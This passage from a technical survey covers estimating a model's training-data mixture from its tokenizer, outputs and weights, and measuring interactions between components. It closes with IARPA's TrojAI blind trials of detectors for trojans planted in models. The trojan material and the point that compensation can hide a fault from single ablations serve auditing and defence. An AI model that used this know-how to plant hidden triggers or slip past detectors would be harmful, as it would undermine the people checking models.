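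The method works because the number of times a pair occurs in a mixture of English and code is the number in the English plus the number in the code. Adding English does not change the count in the code. The mixture does affect which rule the program picks next, but the assessor can read the rules from the list and apply them to each sample separately.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, with 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture. Converted to percentage points, the typical errors in a category's share were:

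| Mixture | Random guess | Better of two simple methods | Merge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 5 sources, such as books and Wikipedia | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

One simple method assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens. The other measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category. English sources are the hardest to separate because they share most of their vocabulary.

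These results depend on samples that resemble the developer's text. When Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia articles for tokenizers trained on general web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a random guess. Leaving out up to 50 of the 112 languages also made the estimates worse, but they were still much better than guessing.

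For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's sample was 99% English and GPT-3.5's was 63% code. It estimated that non-English text made up 39% of GPT-4o's sample, compared with 3% of GPT-3.5's. For the tokenizer that Anthropic apparently used for both Claude 1 and Claude 2, the estimate was 58% code, 39% English and 4% other languages.

These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that 82% of the data for its first LLaMA model came from the web and 4.5% from books. The estimates for LLaMA's tokenizer are 11% web and 23% books, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different collection. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied Llama 3's first 100,000 rules from GPT-3.5, so only the 27,744 rules it added reflect its own data.

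A developer could also withhold the order of the rules. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without its merge list, and notes that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. But withholding the order would not hide everything. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), the evidence that a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset lies mainly in the rare tokens that the dataset uses, and the order of the rules should add little.

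### Mixtures from a model's text and weights

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate the model's training mixture from text it generates. They prompt the model neutrally, sort its output with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of real book passages and 20% of web passages as books. If it labels 34% of the model's output as books, the true share *b* satisfies 0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.34, so *b* is 20%. This correction is additive too, since each generated passage counts towards one domain.

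With six broad domains, the estimated and true mixtures overlapped by 94% to 95% for three of four models and by 79% for the fourth. To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the true and estimated shares for each domain and add them up. Luo and colleagues then tested a newer model, OLMo-3, without changing their settings, and the overlap was 86%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because open models are trained on similar mixtures. Guessing LLaMA's published mixture would give an overlap of 90% for OLMo-1B, where the method gets 94%, and 89% for OLMo-3, where the method gets 86%.

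The correction also fails when two sources are nearly identical. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and listing the two separately reduced the overlap for the smaller LLaMA model from 95% to 42%. If a classifier labels 52% of C4 passages and 48% of other Common Crawl passages as C4, a one-percentage-point error in its output becomes a 25-point error in the estimated share. With 87 programming languages, the overlap was only 30%. Luo and colleagues warn that training a model to follow instructions may change what it writes, so the estimates could be unreliable for commercial chatbots.

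Someone who has the weights can look there for traces of the training mixture. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with a version fine-tuned on known categories of data in unknown proportions. It makes 15 blends of the two sets of weights and measures, at each one, how strongly training on each category would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. A small network, calibrated on known mixtures, converts these measurements into shares. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small and old language models, compared with 15.4 from assuming equal shares. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts mixtures of three collections from weights alone, but only for models with at most 150,000 weights.

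### Adding pair terms

In the tokenizer, no two categories interact. When parts can interact in pairs, the reading becomes

reading = sum of *aᵢxᵢ* + sum over pairs of *bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*

where *xᵢ* is the amount of part *i*, *aᵢ* is the effect of one unit of it alone, and *bᵢⱼ* is the *pair term*, the extra effect of having parts *i* and *j* together.

Suppose a developer may have added any combination of three datasets to a model's training. Alone, books raise the model's score on some test by 3 points, code by 6 and maths by 10. If the effects add, the eight possible combinations give gains of 0, 3, 6, 9, 10, 13, 16 and 19 points. These are all different, so the gain identifies the combination, and 10 points means maths alone. But if books and code together give one extra point, that pair also gives 10 points, and even an exact score cannot distinguish it from maths alone.

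In that example the assessor knows the pair term, but usually it would have to be measured. Measuring the parts one at a time does not reveal it, just as measuring pure ethanol and pure water separately does not show that their mixture will shrink. With *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 parts and 6,670 for the 116 categories that Hayase and colleagues used on commercial tokenizers. Three or more parts may also have a joint effect that no pair has. Allowing for every possible combination of 20 parts takes 2²⁰ − 1 terms, more than a million.

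### Sums and products in the learning coefficient

We can calculate exactly how combining parts affects the learning coefficient λ, the measure of complexity from the section on calibrating without true values. The effect depends on whether the parts' losses add or multiply.

Suppose that one group of weights has excess loss K₁ with coefficient λ₁ and multiplicity *m*₁, and a separate group has K₂ with λ₂ and *m*₂. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the following rules:

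| Combined loss | Learning coefficient | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ + K₂ | λ₁ + λ₂ | *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1 |
| K₁ × K₂, with λ₁ < λ₂ | λ₁ | *m*₁ |
| K₁ × K₂, with λ₁ = λ₂ | λ₁ | *m*₁ + *m*₂ |

The rule for sums comes from the integral of e^(−*N*K) over the weights, which shrinks like *N*^(−λ) as *N* grows, apart from powers of ln *N*. If K = K₁ + K₂, the integral splits into one factor for each group of weights. The factors shrink like *N*^(−λ₁) and *N*^(−λ₂), so their product shrinks like *N*^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)).

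The rule for products uses the integral of K^(−*z*) instead. As *z* rises from zero, this integral first becomes infinite at *z* = λ. If K = K₁ × K₂, the integral also splits into two factors, and it becomes infinite as soon as either factor does, at the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂. If λ₁ = λ₂, the multiplicities add.

A single squared weight has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 1, so the rules give λ = 1 and *m* = 1 for *w*₁² + *w*₂², and λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2 for *w*₁²*w*₂², matching the values listed earlier. Lin states the rules for a threshold equal to twice the learning coefficient. This threshold is 1 for each weight, 2 for the sum and 1 for the product, and halving these values gives the same λ. The formula in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) also gives λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2 for the product.

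Both kinds of combination occur in networks. Two separate networks, each with one weight that should be zero, have a total loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂². A single network that multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and should always return zero, has a loss proportional to *w*₁²*w*₂². This loss is zero if either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. A chain of 50 such weights still has λ = 1/2. An assessor who measured each weight with the others held at 1 would get 1/2 every time, and the results would add up to 25.

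The chain differs from a single weight only in its multiplicity, which rises to 50, and the usual estimators report only λ. The multiplicity can also bias them. By the volume formula given earlier for *w*₁²*w*₂², the low-loss region at ε = 10⁻⁶ shrinks as if the exponent were 0.44, so even an exact measurement at that tolerance would underestimate λ.

### Compensation in language models

A language model's final scores are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. Researchers can therefore calculate a component's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the score of a given token. But later components also read the residual stream, so removing one component changes their inputs and often their outputs.

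McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They concentrated on attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the favoured answer would otherwise have lost. Sometimes a later attention layer compensated for the removed one. In other cases, late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

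That second kind of compensation requires no spare part. If one component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3, although the first component's direct effect was 1.0.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, and found compensation in several model families. They used ordinary text instead of selected facts. The compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the compensation came from the rescaling before the last step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left.

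The pair term for two components A and B follows from three removals:

pair term = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In the small network described earlier, units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 1, removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both changes the output by 1. The separate effects add up to 0, so the pair term is 1.

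GPT-2 Small has a similar arrangement with more parts. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, three heads help the model answer "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for the right name normally leads the score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

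Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup that does nothing in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the assessor measures each component only while the main ones are present. Their method removes the main heads first, then looks for other heads whose removal has become more harmful. It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. The method worked only when they removed the right heads first. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC averaged 0.40.

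Researchers disagree about whether compensation follows a simple rule. Rushing and Nanda thought that a single clear explanation was unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength λ (not the learning coefficient) from +1, its normal value, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much various later components contributed to the verdict, and found that

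contribution = own effect + γ × λ

The slope γ is fixed for each component. It is a pair term in the notation above, since it multiplies the strength of one part by the presence of another. A component with a negative γ always opposes the signal, but less strongly when the signal is weaker. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

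If this holds generally, an assessor could measure a pair term at a few strengths and predict the rest. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for true and false, and the relationship stopped being linear when they pushed the signal well beyond its natural range. In models with two main neurons, weakening both slightly also changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

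Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from a small Pythia model one at a time. As the removals continued, the backups responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress the answer suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained, so reducing it further could offset little of any additional damage.

Removing components one at a time is not enough to certify that a group of them is unimportant, because a hidden fault may remain after any single component is removed and still depend entirely on the group.

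### Interactions between data sources

Training data can interact in its effect on the finished model, even though token counts add. Developers study this in order to choose good mixtures. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), *data mixing laws* express the loss on each kind of text as a function of the shares in the training data. A common form is

loss = *c* + *k* × e^(−(*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + …))

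where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the shares of the sources, and each *t* expresses how much a source helps with that kind of text. A negative *t* means that the source does harm.

For example, the loss on maths problems might be 1.5 + e^(−(2 × maths + code)), where maths and code are shares of the training data and the rest is web text. With web text alone, the loss is 2.50. Making 20% of the data maths lowers it by 0.33, and so does making 40% of the data code. Doing both lowers it by 0.55, less than the sum of 0.66, because the model learns some of the same things from code and maths. An assessor who added the separate effects would overestimate the gain by a fifth.

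This interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If the assessor subtracts *c* from the loss and takes the logarithm, the effects of the sources add exactly. A suitable scale can therefore remove many pair terms, provided the law has the right form and *c* is accurate. A single loss measurement would still not identify the mixture, because 20% maths lowers the loss as much as 40% code. The survey describes Data Proportion Detection, a method that combines such laws with the proportions of different kinds of text that a model generates.

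The amount of repetition also matters. Suppose a source contains 10 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the training data. A trial run on 20 billion tokens uses 2 billion from the source and repeats nothing. A full run on a trillion tokens uses 100 billion, so the model goes through the source ten times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that mixture experiments fail to scale because of such differences. An assessor who calibrates a mixing law on small models could therefore get the wrong shares for a large one, even if the law fits the small models well.

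### When an additive estimate is good enough

Interactions may often be too weak to matter. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer usually affected only a few later layers, and that the compensation was incomplete and roughly proportional to the loss. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones will usually still stand out even if compensation hides a large part of each component's effect. This is a good reason to use separate removals to rank components, but a weaker reason to add up their effects, because an accurate total requires the right sizes as well as the right order.

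An assessor can test additivity by measuring each part alone, adding the results to predict the combined effects of several randomly chosen groups, and then measuring those groups to compare. If all of 60 random groups come within, say, 10% of the prediction, then by the 3/*n* rule at most about 5% of such groups miss by more. The certificate can then include that 10% in its stated error.

Some of the groups should be large, because pair terms that are negligible individually can matter in total. Suppose each of 100 parts has an effect of 1 and each pair adds 0.02. Two parts together have an effect of 2.02, which most experiments could not distinguish from 2. But there are 4,950 pairs, so all 100 parts together have an effect of 199 instead of 100. Testing only the full set isn't enough, because positive and negative pair terms may cancel there but not in smaller groups.

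Random testing is poor at finding a few strong interactions among many weak ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Only 24 of those pairs join one of the three main heads for the Mary and John task to one of the eight backup heads. A test of 100 random pairs has about a 21% chance of including at least one of these 24. Gong and colleagues' method needs only 284 measurements to check all the other heads, but it finds only interactions with the heads that the assessor already knew to remove.

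## Separating parts by taking many readings

The volume of Hiero's crown cannot show how much silver and how much copper it contains, because one equation cannot determine two unknown shares. A second kind of disturbance can supply another equation. Suppose that Archimedes also warms the crown and measures how much heat raises its temperature by one degree. A kilogram of gold needs 129 joules, silver 235 and copper 385, and in an alloy these heats very nearly add. With *s* for the share of silver and *c* for the share of copper,

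volume = 51.8 + 43.5 × *s* + 59.8 × *c*

heat = 129 + 106 × *s* + 256 × *c*

A volume of 64.8 cm³ and a heat of 173 joules fit only one pair of shares, about 15% silver and 11% copper. The solution depends on this small matrix:

| Reading | Effect of silver | Effect of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 43.5 | 59.8 |
| Heat | 106 | 256 |

Weighing the crown under water would not have worked as the second reading. Its apparent weight in grams is 1,000 minus its volume, so the effects of silver and copper would be −43.5 and −59.8. These are the first row's values with the signs reversed, so the second equation would only repeat the first. In general, *k* readings separate *k* parts only if the rows are *linearly independent*, meaning no row is a combination of the others. If the crown might also contain an air bubble, there are three unknowns and Archimedes needs a third independent reading.

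Nearly parallel rows cause a subtler problem, because they amplify measurement errors. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, and that one reading measures *a* + *b* and another measures *a* + 1.1*b*. The readings should be 2 and 2.1. If the second comes out as 2.12, the solution is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1.2, so an error of 0.02 in the reading becomes an error of 0.2 in each estimate. If the second reading had measured *a* − *b* instead, the same error would have moved each estimate by only 0.01. The problem can be detected from the singular values of the matrix, which are 2.05 and 0.049 for the nearly parallel pair. Solving the equations divides the noise in each direction by its singular value, so noise in the weak direction is multiplied by about 20.

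### One attention head at a time

In a language model, the parts might be attention heads. In 2024 George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and others estimated a learning coefficient for one head at a time. They used the same estimator as for a whole model, but the sampler moves only that head's weights and holds the rest at their trained values. They also calculated versions using the loss on one kind of text. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that these restricted coefficients separated the roles of heads in small models with known mechanisms.

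Ji and colleagues tried a harder case, Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components, without looking at the learning coefficients. They then ranked all 144 components by their coefficients and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, so the agreement may not extend far beyond the artificial task.

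They also found that the usual sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature, and everything else typically contributed about 0.03%. The estimate also kept rising as they increased the sampler setting *n*β, because more directions became steep enough to count. An assessor should therefore treat such an estimate as a count of directions steeper than a chosen threshold rather than a measurement of λ, though it may be useful for comparing heads.

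Separate coefficients also don't capture interactions between heads. During training, changes in the total curvature of the eight first-layer heads had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing each head separately, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

### Susceptibilities

A restricted coefficient gives one number per head. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) get many numbers per head by disturbing the data in many ways. Their measure, the *susceptibility*, is named after magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

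The disturbance is a small change in the mixture of text. If *q* is the usual mixture and *q*′ is, say, computer code, the disturbed mixture is

*q_h* = (1 − *h*) × *q* + *h* × *q*′

where *h* is the share of added code. The quantity measured on a head, written φ, is the rise in the usual loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as *h* rises from zero, divided by *n*β.

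Measuring this directly would mean running the sampler again for every mixture, but one run is enough. The sampler draws weight settings with a probability that falls as e^(−*n*βL), where L is the loss on the usual text. Adding a share *h* of code multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−*n*β*h*(L′ − L)), where L′ is the loss on code. Settings that are relatively bad at code become rarer. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. For small *h* this gives

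χ = −covariance of φ and (L′ − L)

Suppose that the sampler has drawn four settings:

| Setting | φ | L′ − L, relative to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average of φ is 0.025 and the covariance is 0.00015, so χ is −0.00015. With *n*β = 30 and 10% code, the average of φ should change by 30 × 0.1 × (−0.00015) = −0.00045. Reweighting the four settings exactly lowers the average to 0.02455, which is the same change.

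The added text can be as small as one token in one context, in which case L′ is the loss on that token alone. A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. They call the opposite case, where such changes tend to make the token more likely, *suppression*.

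The susceptibility to a whole kind of text should be the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens. In the experiments, the two had a correlation of 0.958. The mixtures contained 10% of the new text, so the token averages should have been 10 times as large as the susceptibilities measured with the mixtures, and the fitted slope was 9.8. This confirms that the arithmetic is consistent, although both figures rely on the same kind of sampler.

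### Factorising the response matrix

The results form a *response matrix*, X, with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. If the text contains a number of patterns, such as closing brackets or repeated phrases, the theory implies that

X = CP

where C gives how strongly each token follows each pattern, and P gives how strongly each head responds to each pattern.

Archimedes could fill in his matrix by measuring pure metals, but here the assessor knows neither C nor P. X does not determine them, just as 12 may be 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. For any invertible matrix R, the factors CR and R⁻¹P have the same product as C and P. Baker and colleagues choose one solution with *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Real patterns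 in text need not be perpendicular, so a component may blend several of them. The researchers say the method recovers combinations of the underlying patterns, or a coarser version of them.

They applied it to a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset, and analysed the layers separately.

| Component | Variation explained, layer 1 | Variation explained, layer 2 | Main contrast |
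|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Ends of words against starts of words |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Ends of words against repeated phrases |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly closing brackets |

The first component was nearly the same for every head, which may be partly due to the calculation itself. To get the covariance, Baker and colleagues subtract a product of two averages. The average of φ comes from a run in which only the head's weights move, but the average of L′ − L comes from a run in which all the weights move. All the heads share the second run, so any difference between the two kinds of run could add a similar pattern to every column.

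The main result is that the second component separated the heads in an *induction circuit* from the other heads. Earlier work had found this circuit in the model. It continues repeated phrases, so if "Prior Art" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "Art" when "Prior" appears again. Five of the 16 heads belong to the circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. All five had positive values in the second component, and the other 11 had negative values. Each layer's eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a random division would match the circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. Even allowing for a choice among three components, luck is an unlikely explanation. The circuit also appeared in the second component in three more models, trained from different random starting weights.

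The third component was less clear. Of the five heads with positive values, earlier experiments had linked three to matching brackets.

A second analysis used whole datasets instead of single tokens and included copies of the model saved throughout training. It again separated the two induction heads in the second layer from the other six. But it spread the circuit over two components instead of one, as might be expected when the factorisation is not unique.

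### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. The title refers to the way chemists identify a molecule from the frequencies of light it absorbs. The researchers took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and measured the response of 32 components to each token. Instead of looking for a few directions, they looked for groups of tokens with similar responses:

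1. Rescale each column, then subtract the average of each row. This removes the pattern that all components share.
2. Connect each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar responses.
3. Start from a random token and look for a group around it with few connections to the outside.
4. Discard the group if it has fewer than 20 tokens or has no clear boundary. Otherwise record it as a cluster.
5. Set aside the tokens already covered, and repeat from another token until hardly any are left.

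This gave 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same token. The asterisk in "3\*4" fell into different clusters from the asterisk that marks italics, and opening quotation marks were mostly separated from closing ones. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names *h*, *u* and *y* after a multiplication sign. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

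To test whether the shape of the loss matters, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with samples made by adding random noise to the weights, ignoring the loss. They found 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated, so loss-guided sampling does add detail. But noise alone produced more than half as many clusters as loss-guided sampling, so much of the structure may not depend on sampling from the right distribution.

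### Comparing the clusters with sparse autoencoders

The researchers compared their clusters with the results of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on a model's internal activity. The version they used converts the 512 numbers that describe the activity at one token into a list of 32,768 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original 512 from that list. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. People interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. For example, one feature might be active mainly on the names of months.

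No such features were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues took them from three layers of Pythia-70M. They checked up to 30 examples from each cluster. They counted a feature as a match if its activity on the chosen token was in the top tenth for the surrounding 60 or so tokens in at least 80% of those examples. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most matching features were active on fewer than 5% of the examples from other clusters.

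This agreement is better evidence than the agreement between λ and compressibility in Urdshals and colleagues' experiment. Both of those measures are made by changing the weights and recording the damage. A sparse autoencoder works on the activity of an unmodified model, so an error in the weight sampler should not affect its results. Chance is also a poor explanation, because a feature that was in the top tenth only at random would almost never be there in at least 80% of 30 examples.

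However, both methods could be responding to obvious properties of the text. One cluster consists of opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. Its matching feature was active on 93% of its examples and on 4% of examples from other clusters. Most other clusters contain no parentheses, so a feature active on every opening parenthesis could do about as well, and the 4% figure does not show that both methods found the same specific use. The membership tests had a similar problem until researchers tried classifiers that never queried the model. The equivalent test here would cluster tokens by their neighbouring words alone, then count how many of those clusters match a feature.

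The match also involves two different models, so while it supports the claim that the clusters reflect patterns several Pythia models learn, it is weaker evidence about the mechanisms inside Pythia-14M.

Neither method can be checked against a set of known answers, so an assessor could not turn the 50.8% match rate into an error rate for a certificate. The 251 unmatched clusters could be mistakes, or real patterns that the autoencoders missed or split among several features. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features are normally active on one token while their method assigns it to a single cluster. They treat the comparison as a check on consistency between methods.

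In another, less favourable comparison, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibilities and the change in each token's loss when they removed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. They may be right, since removing a head disturbs the model much more than moving its weights slightly. But a strong correlation would presumably have counted as support too, so the result does not clearly favour either interpretation.

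### Sampling errors and large disturbances

The sampler's errors carry over into every susceptibility. Baker's and Gordon's teams both used four runs of 100 draws for their token-level results. Even with 400 independent draws, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.05 by chance, and successive draws from a sampler are not independent. Adding tokens does not average this error out, because every token uses the same draws. Baker and colleagues repeated their factorisation with ten different samples of tokens and got stable results, but this tests only the effect of the choice of tokens. To check the sampler, an assessor would have to rerun it with new random numbers and factorise the new matrix.

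There is no firm rule for choosing the sampler's settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes choosing them mainly by looking at graphs of the loss and rejecting runs with large spikes or runs that never level off. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) avoids one source of error by studying systems small enough to calculate the loss and its gradient exactly, though it still relies on sampling. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) objects that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible when training actually continues.

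The covariance formula also holds only for small disturbances. If the differences in L′ − L in the four-setting example were ten times as large, and the text changed entirely to code, the formula would put the average of φ at −0.020, down 0.045 from 0.025. The average cannot be that low, because φ is at least 0.01 in every setting. Exact reweighting gives about 0.010. An assessor can use the formula to predict the effect of slightly more code, but not the effect of moving a model to a very different use.

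### The largest models tested

Pythia-1.4B appears to be the largest model whose attention heads have been measured separately. Baker and colleagues put the cost of measuring all its heads at about $5,000 for one saved copy, and the cost grows with the number of components because each needs its own sampling run. Gordon and colleagues found only 249 clusters in this model, about half the 510 they found in Pythia-14M, although a model 100 times as large has presumably learned more patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances between long lists of responses are noisier. When they used responses from the larger models, the original 510 clusters were still much more tightly connected than random groups of tokens.

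The largest run of any kind seems to be the one in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. The model was a *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The test questions came in three groups. In the easy group the better answer was longer or more formatted, in the normal group the two answers matched in style, and in the hard group the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

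Here φ was the loss on each group of questions, with no restriction to one head. The response matrix had three rows and 74,508 columns, with one column for each pair of answers in the training data. Wang and colleagues used the matrix in reverse, an approach introduced in *Patterning* (2026). They specified that the loss should rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, then solved for the weight to give each training pair. Three equations cannot determine 74,508 unknowns, so they chose the solution with the smallest total change.

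They then retrained the model with the new weights. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Within the easy set, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on questions that test whether the model wrongly prefers a refusal. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they restored those pairs to their normal weight and retrained, the drop was only 13.3 points.

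Retraining is a stronger test than a match with another method, because the predictions could have failed. It supports the direction of the measured responses but not their size. According to the linear formula, the requested changes were about as large as the losses themselves, far too large to count as small disturbances. The solution gave negative weights to 5.3% of the pairs, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They also tried several targets and strengths and chose among them using the same benchmark that measured the improvement.

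Inverting a response matrix can also amplify its errors, as it did with the nearly parallel readings. Wang and colleagues note that a good estimate of the matrix does not guarantee a good estimate of its inverse. A standard remedy limits the influence of the weak directions, but they did not test whether it would change their results.

The same training weights also raised accuracy on hard questions in two other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points with 27 billion. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 2.8 points. The researchers calculated no new susceptibilities for any of these models, so the 27-billion-parameter result does not increase the largest model size at which anyone has measured them.

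## Blind trials on models with planted faults

An assessor can measure a detector's error rates only on models already known to have or lack the fault. For hidden faults, researchers usually have to make these models themselves. They train some with a planted fault and some without, hide the labels, and count how often the detector classifies a model correctly. The two groups should differ only in the fault. If the faulty models also received more training, a detector could succeed by recognising the extra training and then fail on sets of models that lack this difference.

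### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme of such trials, in 2020. A *trojan* is a planted fault that stays dormant until a particular *trigger* appears in the input. For instance, a trojaned model that reads traffic signs might work normally except when a stop sign has a yellow square on it. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 24 rounds of detection, which covered image recognition, language tasks, malware detection and agents trained by trial and error.

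In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a mixture of clean and trojaned models. It gave the competing teams a labeled calibration set of these models. The teams submitted their detectors as programs, and NIST ran them on a test set whose labels it kept secret. Each program had to return the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST also ran the best detectors on a second secret set, the holdout.

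The early rounds scored detectors by *cross-entropy*, the average negative natural log of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. To beat an early round, a team needed about 0.345, the score of a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 71%. NIST later made AUROC the main score because it measures how well a detector separates models with planted faults from those without, and does not penalise badly calibrated probabilities.

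Such trials take a lot of computing time. One image-classification round used 288 models, and even simple models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a powerful chip. If half of the 288 were clean and a detector flagged none of those 144, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. The 288 were also a very small sample of the about 900 million models possible with the settings NIST could vary in that round.

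### Detectors that read only the weights

Some TrojAI detectors never ran the model under test. One calculated summary statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights and their singular values. An ordinary classifier then learned from the labelled models how to use these statistics to detect trojans. Another turned each layer's weights and eigenvalues into histograms with 100 bins and gave these to a neural network that ignored the order of the layers. A third subtracted the weights of a reference model, selected the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from trojaned models in the labelled set, and fitted a linear classifier to them.

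| Type of model | Summary figures | Histograms | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, 2022 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.67 | – |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| Trial-and-error agents, first round | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
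| Trial-and-error agents, second round | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | – | – |

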